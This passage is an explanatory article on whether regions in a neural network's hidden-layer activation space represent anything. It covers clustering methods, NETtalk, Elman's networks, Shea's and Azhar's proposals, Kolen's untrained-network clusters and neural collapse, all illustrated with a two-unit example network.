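# Regions in a neural network's hidden-layer activation space: how to find them and whether they represent

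## Hidden layers, activation space and the question of representation

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the thing in the photograph, by passing numbers through successive layers of simple processing units. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. A hidden layer's activity at any moment is a list of numbers, one per unit, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in the layer's activation space (called "state space" or "hidden unit space" in older writing). Once a network has learned to sort inputs into classes, inputs of the same class tend to produce points in the same region of that space. This has led philosophers and machine-learning researchers to ask whether the network uses these regions to represent the things it classifies. They disagree about how to draw the regions and about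 whether the regions represent anything.

### Units, layers and training

A unit receives a number from each unit that feeds into it and multiplies that number by a weight, the positive or negative strength of the connection. It then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. A fixed formula, the activation function, converts the total into the unit's own activation. For example, if a unit receives inputs of 1 and 0.5 through weights of 0.8 and −0.4 and has a bias of 0.1, the total is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7.

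The activation function determines what happens to the 0.7. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, squeezes every total into the range between −1 and 1, so 0.7 becomes about 0.60 and −0.7 becomes about −0.60. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, keeps positive totals as they are and replaces negative ones with zero, so that ReLU(a) = max(0, a). A ReLU unit is thus either on or off, while a tanh unit varies smoothly across its range. Without a nonlinear function such as these, two layers of multiplying and adding would collapse into one, so extra layers would add nothing.

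In a feedforward network, activity travels only from input to output. The last step of a classifier is the readout, which turns the activity of the final hidden layer into scores for the classes. With several output units, the class with the highest score is the network's answer. With two classes, a single output unit is enough, since a positive value can stand for one class and a negative value for the other.

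A network learns its weights through training. In supervised training, it starts with random weights and receives many examples together with the right answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes a network that sorts photographs of faces by sex. When a man's face comes in, the training procedure adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that raises the "male" output and lowers the "female" one, and it repeats this over the whole set of photographs many times. Backpropagation is the usual way to calculate the direction of each adjustment. The right answers specify what the output units should do, but not what the hidden units should do. *Representation in Neural Networks* (Townsend, 2023) points out that the designer chooses the coding at the input and output, while training produces the patterns in the hidden layer.

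A trained network's architecture, weights and activation function together determine its response to every possible input. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, argues that this description is too specific to explain much. Two networks with the same design and the same training examples usually end up with quite different weights, because their random starting weights and the order of the examples differ. Yet both give correct answers, often even for inputs outside the training set. Since the weights differ, an explanation of that success should appeal to something the two networks have in common, possibly regions of activation space.

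### From a layer's activity to a point in space

A layer with *n* units has an activation space with *n* axes, one for each unit. If a layer's three hidden units have activations of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, its activation point is (0.2, 0.7, 0.1). Each input produces one point, and similar activations give neighbouring points. To map the space, an experimenter freezes the weights after training, presents the inputs again and records the hidden activity for each.

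The activation space of a hidden layer with three units can be plotted in full. Townsend does this for a network that sorts reflectance spectra (measurements of how much light a surface reflects at each wavelength) into five colours, and the points for each colour are close together. Larger layers can't be plotted this way. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) work with a space of 40,768 dimensions at one layer of the image classifier InceptionV1. Distance and position are defined the same way in these larger spaces.

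Hidden units often can't be interpreted one at a time, as if each stood for one thing. Black and colleagues show a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Conversely, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that NETtalk, a 1987 network that converted written English into speech sounds, had no unit for vowels and none for consonants. Vowels and consonants instead produced two different characteristic patterns across all the hidden units. Each point in activation space corresponds to a whole pattern, so different patterns have different positions.

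### What it means to divide the space

Paul Churchland, the philosopher who did most to bring activation spaces into the philosophy of mind, favoured Garrison Cottrell's face-recognition network as an illustration. The network took in 64-by-64-pixel photographs, and its output units indicated whether the picture showed a face, whether the face was male or female, and whose it was. Townsend reports that it correctly named the person in 98% of new photographs of the eleven people in its training set, and that it separated faces from other scenes without error even when all the pictures were new, but got the sex of strangers right only about 80% of the time. Its hidden activation space had one region for faces and another for everything else, and the face region contained a male and a female region.

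Descriptions such as "the space is divided into task-relevant regions" are common, but they can mean several different things. They may mean that the activation points form clusters, groups of points that lie close to one another and far from the rest. The regions are then the clusters, and the empty space between them belongs to no region.

The same words may describe the readout instead. The readout produces an answer for every position in the space, including positions that no input has ever reached, so it cuts up the whole space and leaves no gaps. All the positions that lead to the same output class form a decision region. (Machine-learning papers more often apply this term to the inputs themselves. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018), for instance, defines it as the set of inputs for which the network predicts a given class. The decision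 regions that matter here lie in the activation space of a hidden layer.)

If a network has more ReLU units after the hidden layer, they provide another way to divide the activation space into regions. Each later unit is on in one part of the space and off in the rest. A linear region is the set of points where exactly the same later units are on. Within a linear region, the rest of the network acts as a single affine map, which means it multiplies the activations by fixed numbers and adds constants.

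Regions in activation space depend on training to varying degrees. An untrained network already has decision regions and linear regions, because any set of weights produces them. Training can move the borders, and it can move the activation points so that inputs of one class fall on the same side. Calling the regions "task-relevant" therefore claims substantially more than saying the space is "divided", and anyone who makes that claim has to show that the regions line up with the task.

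A polytope is a flat-sided shape, the counterpart of a polygon in any number of dimensions, and the literature on hidden layers uses the word for two different things. Azhar (2014), in *Polytopes as vehicles of informational content in feedforward neural networks*, uses it for decision regions, while Black and colleagues use it for linear regions. In a deep ReLU network, one decision region can stretch across many linear regions, and the border between two classes can run through the middle of a linear region. A reader who applies a result about one kind of polytope to the other will therefore probably draw a wrong conclusion. Wedenborg, Nørskov and colleagues (2026) use the word in another way in *The Polytopal Neural Network*, where they build networks in which the designer imposes a polytope structure on each layer from the start, rather than finding regions in an ordinary trained network.

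### Where the question came from

The question of representation grew out of connectionism, the movement in cognitive science that tries to explain intellectual abilities with neural networks. In the 1980s, NETtalk and similar models performed tasks for which nobody had written down the rules, and philosophers wanted to know what inside them, if anything, played the part that symbols play in a conventional computer. Churchland proposed state-space semantics, the view that the meaning of a pattern of activity depends on its position in activation space. Modellers had similar ideas. A 1992 conference paper, *Intersecting regions*, reported that networks trained on visual scenes used the overlap of neighbouring regions to represent combinations of features. Shea proposed in his thesis, and then in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007), that clusters carry meaning, and Azhar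 proposed that decision regions do. Black and colleagues developed the polytope lens in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out how trained networks produce their outputs. They were challenging the field's common assumption that the basic unit of description is a direction, a line through activation space along which the strength of one feature varies. Researchers have since used regions to study language models. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) describes the activation spaces of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B with as many as 32,000 regions each.

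### Vehicle, content and misrepresentation

Machine-learning researchers often use "representation" for any pattern of activity between input and output, so every activation point is a representation by definition. Philosophers use the word more narrowly. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) describes representations as internal components whose function is to encode information about things outside the system and thereby drive appropriate behaviour.

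Representation in this narrower sense involves a vehicle, the physical item that does the representing, and its content, which is what the vehicle represents. On a paper map, for example, a small black bar printed across a blue line is a vehicle, and its content is that a bridge crosses the river at that spot. Vehicle and content have different properties; the bar, unlike the bridge, is two millimetres long. If a flood carries the bridge away, the ink stays the same, but its content becomes false and the map misrepresents the river. A coffee stain on the same map is evidence that somebody once put a cup there, but it cannot be false because it has no content. The online essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* also uses maps to explain vehicle and content.

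In a neural network, the vehicle might be a region of activation space, and its content might be that the photograph shows a face. If a picture of a football then produced a point in that region, the network would misrepresent the football as a face. But this assumes that the region already has that content, and without it there would be no misrepresentation. A mapmaker decided what the black bar stands for, but nobody assigned contents to regions of the hidden layer. Correlation alone does not obviously determine a region's content, since activity that correlates with faces also correlates with ovals, skin tones and pairs of dark spots above a horizontal line. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) states the general requirement that a theory of representation explain how a state comes to have one determinate content when it stands in causal and statistical relations to many things.

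The word "feature" tends to blur the distinction between a representation's vehicle and its content. Williams and colleagues observe that interpretability researchers sometimes use it for a component of the model, such as a unit or a direction, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. A report that a layer "contains a face feature" may therefore be about the vehicle, the content or both.

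### Three claims to keep apart

"The regions of this hidden layer represent the classes" bundles together three claims, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

- **The regions exist.** This is a claim about geometry. Recorded activity can bear it out in the case of clusters, and the weights can in the case of decision regions and linear regions.
- **The network's behaviour depends on them.** This is a claim about cause and effect. It calls for an experiment in which someone changes the hidden activity and watches what happens to the output.
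- **They represent.** This is a claim about content, and it requires an account of what would make the content true or false.

A cluster may be clearly visible in a layer even though the network's classification does not depend on it, because the readout gives the same answer on both sides of the gap. The classification may also depend on a cluster that represents nothing, just as a car's handling depends on the pressure in its tyres although the pressure does not represent the road. For this reason, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) both require more than dependence for representation. An internal state must carry information about some property, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property.

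### A small network as a running example

A network with two hidden units is small enough to check by hand. Both hidden units use tanh, so their activations, *h*₁ and *h*₂, always lie between −1 and 1, and the activation space is a square. They feed a single output unit, whose activation is

*y* = tanh(2*h*₁ + 3*h*₂ + 0.3).

A positive *y* means class A and a negative *y* means class B. The weights of 2 and 3, the bias of 0.3 and the cut-off at zero come from Townsend's illustration of Azhar's proposal. The five inputs below are invented. Four have known classes, and the fifth is new to the network and has no label.

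| Input | Class | *h*₁ | *h*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A2 | A | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B1 | B | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| B2 | B | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| New input | unlabelled | 0.1 | −0.1 |

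## Finding regions by clustering activation points

In the example network, the activation points for the four labelled inputs form two tight pairs, one near the upper right corner of the square and the other near the lower left. With two hidden units, these pairs are easy to see on a plot. Clustering methods find such groups by calculation, so they also work in layers with hundreds or thousands of units.

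### From recorded activity to distances

Shea describes the procedure for a feedforward classifier that has finished its supervised training:

1. Freeze the weights.
2. Present the inputs again, one at a time.
3. Record the activation of every unit in the chosen hidden layer.
4. Drop the inputs that the network still classifies wrongly.
5. Calculate the distance between every pair of remaining points.
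6. Group the points into clusters.

Step 4 drops the misclassified inputs, which reflects Shea's aim of explaining how networks get answers right. These inputs are likely to include those whose points lie between groups, so dropping them can make the clusters look more clearly separated than they are. A cautious analyst would cluster the points both with and without these inputs.

Step 5 usually uses Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences along the axes. A1 and A2 differ by 0.1 on each axis, so they are √(0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 0.14 apart. The example network classifies all four labelled inputs correctly, so all four remain in the clustering. The table also gives distances for the new input, which has no label to check and is not used to form the clusters.

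| | A2 | B1 | B2 | New input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.14 | 2.34 | 2.40 | 1.20 |
| A2 | | 2.33 | 2.41 | 1.22 |
| B1 | | | 0.22 | 1.17 |
| B2 | | | | 1.20 |

The distances within the pairs are 0.14 and 0.22, while points in different pairs are at least 2.33 apart, so any reasonable method will find two clusters.

### Hierarchical clustering, k-means and HDBSCAN

Hierarchical clustering starts with each point in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one remains. A1 and A2 merge first, at a distance of 0.14, followed by B1 and B2 at 0.22. The distance at which these two pairs merge depends on the linkage rule, which defines how far apart two groups are. Single linkage uses the distance between their closest members (2.33), complete linkage the distance between their most distant members (2.41), and average linkage the mean distance over all pairs (2.37).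 Single linkage tends to produce long chains of points, while complete linkage tends to produce compact groups. The result is a tree, or dendrogram, in which the height of each join is the distance of the merger. Cutting this tree anywhere between 0.22 and 2.33 gives two clusters, and the width of that gap is a good reason to stop at two.

With k-means, the analyst chooses the number of groups, *k*, in advance. The algorithm places *k* centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until no point changes group. With *k* = 2, it finds the A pair and the B pair, with centres at (0.85, 0.85) and (−0.85, −0.80). With *k* = 3, it still returns three groups, and its best solution separates B1 from B2, though the data give no reason to split them. If the analyst adds the new input and keeps *k* = 2, that point can end up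 in either group, depending on where the centres started.

HDBSCAN (hierarchical density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise) looks for clusters where points are dense. It first stretches the distances around isolated points by treating any two points as at least as far apart as either is from its own *m*-th nearest neighbour, where the analyst chooses *m*. It then builds a hierarchy from the stretched distances and keeps groups that meet a minimum size and persist over a wide range of densities. The analyst doesn't have to choose the number of clusters, and clusters can have irregular shapes. The algorithm can also label points in sparse areas as noise, which fits the idea that the space between clusters belongs to no region. The example network's five points are too few to estimate density, so they can't test the method.

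Whatever the clustering method, the clusters depend on the layer, the inputs and the distance measure. Points that are scattered in an early layer may be close together in a later one, so a cluster always belongs to a particular layer. Photographs without faces cannot reveal a face cluster. Euclidean distance depends on how strongly the units respond, and rescaling a unit changes it. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between patterns, so it is zero between a weak and a strong version of the same pattern.

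The number of groups is often set by convention. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, used k-means to sort the vocabularies of language models into 10 groups and repeated the main measurements with 20 and 50. Runs with different random starts agreed reasonably well, at 0.76 on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement. The groups matched parts of speech only loosely, at 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a stable grouping does not necessarily correspond to linguistic categories.

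### NETtalk's vowels and Elman's word categories

Cluster analysis became popular among connectionists through NETtalk, a network that took in seven letters of text at a time and produced the sound of the middle one. Sejnowski and Rosenberg, who built it, examined a version with 80 hidden units that had reached 95% correct on 1,000 common words. They averaged the hidden activity for each of the 79 letter-sound pairings, such as the letter *l* with the sound /l/, and grouped the averages by hierarchical clustering, with Euclidean distance and complete linkage. The main split separated all the vowels from all the consonants. The vowels then divided by letter, while the consonants divided more by similarity of sound. Three networks with different random starting weights produced the same hierarchy, apart from details.

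Shea treats the split between vowels and consonants as an intermediate classification that the hidden layer makes on the way to the individual sounds. Most of NETtalk's 26 output units stood for articulatory features, such as "labial", "stop" or "high", although Shea describes the network as having one output unit per sound. Sejnowski and Rosenberg's list of codes gives vowels and consonants largely different features, so the correct outputs used in training already separated the two categories to a great extent. The designers' output code therefore strongly influenced the clusters that formed in the hidden layer.

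Elman (1990) used a task in which neither the inputs nor the correct outputs marked any categories. He used a simple recurrent network, which, unlike a feedforward network, receives a copy of its previous hidden activity as extra input at each step. He trained it to predict each next word in a sequence of 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", with no breaks between them. Each of the 29 words in the vocabulary had its own input unit, so the code for "cat" was no more similar to the code for "dog" than to the code for "smash".

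After six training passes through the sentences, Elman froze the weights, presented all 27,354 words again and recorded the activations of the 150 hidden units. He averaged the activations for each word and clustered the 29 averages into a tree, which divided into verbs and nouns. The verbs divided according to whether they took an object, and the nouns divided into animate and inanimate, with smaller groups for humans, animals, food and breakable things. Elman also replaced "man" throughout with an invented word, "zog", without further training. The average for "zog" had the same position relative to the other words as the average for "man" had.

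In a footnote, Elman passes on Tony Plate's warning about the averaging. Hidden activity in such a network depends heavily on the preceding words, and nouns tend to follow similar words, so the average patterns for different nouns will be similar even if the network has learned nothing. The remedy is to cluster individual occurrences instead. The "zog" test seems open to the same objection, since "zog" appeared in exactly the contexts where "man" had been.

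Averaging the activations for each word also hides differences that depend on the sentence. "Window" is a noun in both "the window broke" and "the boy broke the window", but it is the subject of the first and the object of the second. Elman (1991) Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure considered the earlier results limited for this reason. It analyzed sentences with relative clauses using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the points vary most.

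### Shea's proposal that clusters are vehicles

Modellers used clusters to summarise what a network had learned. Shea makes the stronger claim that clusters are the vehicles of content in the hidden layer. He argues mainly against what he calls the microfeatural assumption, that each hidden unit stands for a property and a pattern of activation stands for a combination of these properties. On this assumption, adding or removing a unit changes the content of every pattern, and two networks with different units will rarely share any contents.

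Shea sets four requirements for anything that is to count as a vehicle in these networks:

- It must abstract away from particular activation patterns and weights.
- It must capture something about the network that could be the mechanism by which it performs its task.
- Other networks trained on the same task must be able to share it.
- It must help to explain how the network gives correct answers to inputs outside its training set.

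Clusters do well on the first requirement, since many patterns fall into one cluster and networks with different weights can have corresponding clusters. The matching trees of the three NETtalk networks are evidence that clusters also do well on the third. The second and fourth requirements need separate arguments.

The proposal has two versions. In the modest version, the basic items are the patterns at the cluster centres, and every other pattern is a combination of these and gets its content from them. In the radical version, all patterns within a cluster count as the same item. Shea compares this with a digital computer, where any voltage from 0 to 1.4 volts counts as a 0 and any higher voltage as a 1, so a description of the program can ignore the exact voltages. He thinks the modest version is enough for his argument.

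The modest version is hard to apply to points outside the clusters. In the example network, the new input at (0.1, −0.1) can only be written as a combination of the two centres by adding about −3.9 times the A centre to −4 times the B centre, and it is hard to see what content such a mixture would have. In a layer with more units than clusters, most patterns are not combinations of the centres.

The radical version avoids this problem by not covering such points, but it loses information whenever later layers respond to differences within a cluster. Cottrell's network had to recognise individual people, so positions inside its face region mattered. Shea accepts this and allows a second, finer level of items beneath the clusters. In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (2021), Shea applies the general approach to deep networks and identifies the representations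 with distributed patterns of activation in each layer's state space.

### Nearness and similar treatment

Shea argues that clusters matter to the mechanism, rather than some other arrangement of points, because points close together in a hidden layer are similar starting points for the next step of processing. The next layer therefore processes them similarly whatever its weights are. He adds that nearness is the only way to ensure this.

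The example network shows that the second claim is false for a network with fixed weights. Its readout calculates the score 2*h*₁ + 3*h*₂ + 0.3. The score is 0.3 at the point (0, 0) and also at (0.6, −0.4), where it is 1.2 − 1.2 + 0.3. These points are 0.72 apart, five times the distance between A1 and A2, but the output is the same. Any step in the direction (3, −2) leaves the score unchanged because the gain from the first unit cancels the loss from the second. A layer with more units than the next layer always has such directions.

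Two nearby activation points can get different answers. The point (−0.1, −0.1) is only 0.14 from (0, 0), but its score is −0.2, so the network puts it in class B, while (0, 0) is in class A. The scores of two points can differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them, which for this readout is √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6. Larger weights raise this limit, and near the border between the classes, even a small change in score can change the answer.

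Shea grants that a network's weights may bring distant points together at the next layer, and that they must do so somewhere if the network is to succeed. He may therefore be claiming only that nearness is the one thing that produces similar treatment regardless of the weights. But an explanation of what a trained network does can use its actual weights. Shea's argument shows why the network will treat all the points in a tight cluster alike if the cluster is far from any border, but it doesn't show that clusters are the only groupings that matter.

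The new input's nearest cluster centre is B's, at a distance of 1.18, compared with 1.21 for A's. But the network assigns the input to class A because its score is 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.2.

### The argument from generalisation

Shea attributes content to clusters mainly because networks can classify inputs they were not trained on. A NETtalk network with 120 hidden units, trained on 1,000 words, averaged 77% on a dictionary of 20,012 words. Memorisation cannot account for this. Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimate that the standard network could store about 80,000 bits in its weights, whereas the dictionary contained nearly 2,000,000 bits.

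According to Shea, new inputs often produce points inside the clusters that the training inputs formed, so the network can treat them as it treated familiar inputs. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if this kept producing right answers unless the new inputs shared something with the old ones. Since the input patterns are new, what they share must be a property of the things themselves, which the cluster tracks. Shea concludes that the cluster represents that property, roughly the one that is common to its inputs, distinctive of them and relevant to the task.

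Shea sets four conditions. The network must classify some new inputs correctly, those inputs must fall into the existing clusters, they must do so because they share a property with the training inputs in those clusters, and that property must be relevant to the task. He leaves it to experiments to show how many networks meet all four. The NETtalk results establish the first condition for that network, but the published tree contains averages over training words, so it does not show where new words fall. For the second condition, Shea relies on studies of other networks.

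The weakest step in the argument is from "new" to "different in kind". A photograph of a face with one pixel altered is a new input pattern, but its activation point will almost certainly be close to the original's because small changes in the input produce small changes in the hidden layer. This explains the closeness without any appeal to faces. The argument is stronger when a new input is not especially similar to the training inputs of its class but still joins their cluster. An analyst can look for such cases by measuring distances in both the input layer and the hidden layer.

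A network can also generalise without clusters. The new input in the example lies outside both clusters, but the readout still assigns it to class A. If A is its true class, the network has generalised correctly to a point outside any cluster. Anyone who claims that clusters help generalisation would need to show that an answer is more likely to be correct when the point lies in a class's cluster than when it is merely on that class's side of the border.

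Shea also supports his case with a well-known story in which a network trained to spot camouflaged tanks failed on a new batch of photographs because it had picked up differences in lighting between morning and afternoon. He acknowledges in a footnote that the researchers never published this work, so the story has no value as evidence.

### Clusters that do not come from training

A cluster can reflect what a network has learned only if training produced or sharpened it. The basic check is to build the same network with random weights, give it the same inputs and repeat the analysis. Even an untrained feedforward network can have clusters that come from its inputs. If all the photographs of one class were dark and all of the other were bright, their points would form two groups under almost any weights. Clustering the raw inputs too can help identify such cases.

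Shea states in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* that NETtalk had no relevant clusters before training. This may well be right, but the clustering trees Sejnowski and Rosenberg published come from trained networks, so they cannot confirm it.

Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, showed that recurrent networks form clusters even with random weights. He explained that each input symbol transforms the hidden activity in its own way, and that these transformations usually shrink distances. He illustrated this with three transformations of a square with sides of length 1. All three halve both coordinates. The first then adds 0.5 to the vertical coordinate, the second adds nothing, and the third adds 0.5 to the horizontal coordinate. Wherever the activity was, it moves to the upper left quarter after the first symbol,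 the lower left after the second, and the lower right after the third. The last two symbols together determine its position to within a sixteenth of the square. Sequences that end in the same symbols therefore form clusters, with smaller clusters inside them.

Kolen applied this to the Reber grammar, a small artificial grammar from psychological experiments on learning. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) had trained networks on strings from a grammar of this type. They reported that the hidden activity encoded prediction-relevant information about the path through the grammar. Kolen drew random weights for a two-unit network and plotted the activity for all Reber strings of up to eight symbols. The points clustered by the last two symbols, which determine the current state in this grammar, so the clusters matched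 the grammar's states before any learning. Kolen notes that the earlier team's diagram of an untrained network already showed grouping by the latest symbol. On his account, training appears to adjust the readout to attach suitable labels to clusters that already existed.

Kolen limits his conclusion to recurrent networks and allows that cluster analysis may be justified for feedforward ones. His conclusion therefore applies to Elman's word predictor but not to NETtalk. Given this conclusion and Plate's warning about averages, Elman's tree is not good evidence of learning without an untrained network for comparison. Elman's network did learn to predict the next word, with a mean cosine of 0.916 between its outputs and the true probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. But this does not show that training created the word clusters.

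The activation function can also produce groups. For example, tanh turns summed inputs of 2 and 4 into activations of 0.96 and 0.999. Large differences almost disappear near the limits of its range, so large summed inputs crowd points towards the edges and corners of the activation space. A layer of three tanh units has eight corners. Training determines which inputs go to which corner, but large random weights would also push points into corners, so the best comparison is an untrained network with weights about as large as the trained network's.

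K-means can find seemingly well-separated groups even in random points. Earlier work, including a previous version of Abrahao's paper, reported that k-means groups of words from language models were hundreds of times better separated than shuffled groups. Abrahao then compared the word groups with clouds of random points that varied to the same extent in the same directions but contained no linguistic structure. The separation in the random clouds was within a factor of 1.1 to 1.75 of that in the real data. This comparison is deliberately strict, because the real categories helped to create the directions of variation that the random clouds copy. Untrained language models are a more favourable baseline, with about a tenth as much category structure as trained ones.

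### Neural collapse

The best evidence that training itself can create clusters is neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. They studied image classifiers that were trained long after they had learned to classify nearly all the training images. In the last hidden layer, the points of each class contract towards a single position, and these positions form a highly regular arrangement.

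Neural collapse has four defining properties. Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, gives measures for the first three, which all fall to zero as collapse becomes complete. In the table, *K* is the number of classes, and a "centred" class mean is the class mean minus the mean of all points. The last column applies the properties to the example network, with weights (2, 3) for class A and (−2, −3) for class B.

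| Property | Measure | Example network |
|---|---|---|
| Points of one class converge | Variance within classes divided by variance between classes | 0.006 |
| Centred class means are equally long and equally far apart in angle | Average gap between the cosine of each pair of means and −1/(*K* − 1) | 0 |
| Readout weights line up with the centred class means | 1 minus the average cosine between each class's weights and its mean | 0.02 |
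| The network chooses the class with the nearest mean | Share of inputs on which the two rules differ | None of the four labelled inputs, but they differ on the new input |

The arrangement in the second row is called a simplex equiangular tight frame. With three classes it is an equilateral triangle, and with four it is a regular tetrahedron. The example network's perfect score of 0 is uninformative because the network has only two classes, and two centred means always point in opposite directions.

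Abrahao proves a more general version of this point. Centred means add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero. If all *K* means have length *r*, this gives *Kr*² + *K*(*K* − 1)*r*² × (average cosine) = 0, so the average cosine must equal −1/(*K* − 1) whatever the network has learned. Papers that offered the average cosine as evidence of collapse, including an earlier version of Abrahao's, were therefore reporting a value fixed by arithmetic. Rupa's measure avoids this problem for three or more classes because it takes the gap for each pair before averaging.

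Collapse happens late in training, and ordinary training may not reach it. Rupa studied fully connected and residual networks (in which some connections skip layers) on three sets of small images. In one test with the usual cross-entropy loss, a fully connected network classified all training images correctly from the tenth pass through the data. After 600 passes, its ratio of within-class to between-class variance was still above 0.076, compared with the strict collapse criterion of 0.01. To reach collapse efficiently, Rupa trained for 200 passes with cross-entropy and then switched to a squared-error loss.

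Networks with ReLU units could meet the strict criterion, while tanh networks levelled off between roughly 0.03 and 0.08. Too little or too much weight decay, a penalty on large weights, prevented collapse. Depth, width and moderate changes in weight decay affected when it happened. In every run that met the strict criterion, collapse came after the average length of the activation vectors fell to a value characteristic of the network type and dataset. When Rupa multiplied the activations by 0.3 or 3 and resumed training, their average length returned to that value.

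Collapse also builds up through the layers of a trained network, as the ratio of within-class to between-class variance falls from each layer to the next. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives a rule for this fall in networks without nonlinear activation functions, under a symmetry assumption about the inputs. Each layer reduces the ratio by a constant factor, and the total reduction depends mainly on the number of hidden layers divided by their width. In a comparable network, clusters should be weak in early layers and strong in late ones. How far the exact rule applies to nonlinear networks is an open question.

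Neural collapse gives Shea's proposal some support. Complete collapse would make the radical version almost exactly true, since all the patterns in a cluster would be nearly identical. But each cluster would correspond to one output class, so intermediate categories such as vowels and consonants would have to be found in earlier layers. The equal spacing between clusters would also remove any information about which classes resemble one another. Rupa measured collapse on the training images, whereas Shea's argument depends on where new inputs fall.

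### Why language models do not collapse

A language model is also a classifier, since it selects the next token (a word or part of a word) from a fixed vocabulary. Abrahao tested whether its activation points cluster in the same way, using 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. For each token, Abrahao collected the late-layer activity at all positions where that token came next, and divided the total variance into three shares. Differences between the ten k-means categories accounted for 4–12% of the variance, and differences between tokens in the same category for another 4–13%. The remaining 79–91% came from differences between the contexts in which the same token came next. The one exception was GPT-2 XL, where the category share was 28% and the category means lay almost on a single line.

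In the largest Pythia model, with 6.9 billion parameters, 89% of the variance was within tokens, compared with 83% in the smallest, with 70 million, so model size does not seem to explain the lack of collapse. The result was almost the same for about 550 token types as for more than 24,000, so it was not limited to frequent tokens.

Abrahao argues that the spread exists because it is useful. If the choice between "cat" and "dog" depends on the context, the activity before these words has to differ between contexts for the readout to choose correctly. For categories of two tokens, Abrahao proves that the spread must be at least proportional to the information the context gives about which token comes next. In four models, each tested with four ways of forming the categories, the tokens' mean points were more spread out in categories where context mattered more. Total variance did not follow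 this pattern, so the theory does not yet account for all of the spread.

The figures show that cluster labels leave out most of the variation. With ten categories, about 60% of the models' prediction error came from choosing among tokens in the same category, so part of what the labels leave out matters to prediction. Word categories may still be relevant to a language model, because a small share of variance could be important to the output.

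The clusters also change during training. In the Pythia models, the category share rose sharply after 32 to 64 training steps and peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand. By the middle of training it had fallen to 5–7%, while the models' predictions kept improving. It then grew by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six model sizes. Abrahao repeated the analysis on OLMo-2, another family of models, with four criteria fixed in advance. The results met three of them, and the category share reached its lowest point after about the same amount of training text as in Pythia.

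## Finding regions from the output layer's decision boundaries

Clustering methods start from recorded activation points and ignore the weights after the hidden layer. Azhar's account of decision regions starts from those weights. In 1992, *Intersecting regions* had already described hidden-unit space in the connectionist literature as made up of regions that each correspond to a class of equivalent outputs. Azhar added the claim that these regions are the vehicles of content.

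### The boundary in the example network

The example network's output is *y* = tanh(2*h*₁ + 3*h*₂ + 0.3). The tanh of a number is positive exactly when the number itself is positive, so the sign of *y* depends only on the score 2*h*₁ + 3*h*₂ + 0.3. The boundary between the two classes consists of the points where this score is zero:

2*h*₁ + 3*h*₂ + 0.3 = 0, or equivalently *h*₂ = −⅔*h*₁ − 0.1.

This is a straight line that crosses the square from (−1, 0.57) to (1, −0.77). Class A's decision region is everything above the line, which is 55% of the square, and class B's is everything below it. A point's distance from the line is its score divided by √13 ≈ 3.6, the length of the weight vector (2, 3).

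| Input | Score | Output *y* | Distance from boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4.5 | 0.9998 | 1.25 |
| A2 | 4.6 | 0.9998 | 1.28 |
| B1 | −3.6 | −0.9985 | 1.00 |
| B2 | −4.0 | −0.9993 | 1.11 |
| New input | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The new input is so close to the boundary that a small change in either hidden unit would move it from class A into class B.

### Two thresholds and an undecided band

Azhar's definition uses two thresholds, *T*₁ and *T*₂, to allow for a network that sometimes gives no answer. An output above *T*₁ indicates the first class, an output below *T*₂ indicates the second, and an output between the thresholds indicates neither.

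With *T*₁ = 0.5 and *T*₂ = −0.5, for example, the network classifies an input as A if its score is above 0.55 and as B if its score is below −0.55, because tanh(0.55) ≈ 0.5. The undecided band is a strip about 0.30 wide that runs along the old boundary and covers 18% of the square. The new input has an output of 0.20, so it falls inside the strip and receives no class. If both thresholds are zero, the strip shrinks to the old boundary line and the two decision regions fill the space.

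Townsend describes these rules inconsistently. In the prose, outputs above *T*₁ belong to the first class, but in the accompanying formulas, outputs below *T*₁ belong to the first class and outputs of at least *T*₂ belong to the second. If the thresholds are equal, the two versions give the same boundary but swap the names of the regions. Townsend also writes that positive outputs indicate the first class, and the example network follows that convention.

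The analyst chooses the thresholds, just as they would choose the number of clusters in k-means. With thresholds of ±0.999, B1 would fall into the undecided band, even though it is a labelled example that the network classifies correctly. The analyst should therefore base the thresholds on how the output is used. If a later process acts on any positive value, the right threshold is zero.

### Misclassified inputs and Azhar's networks

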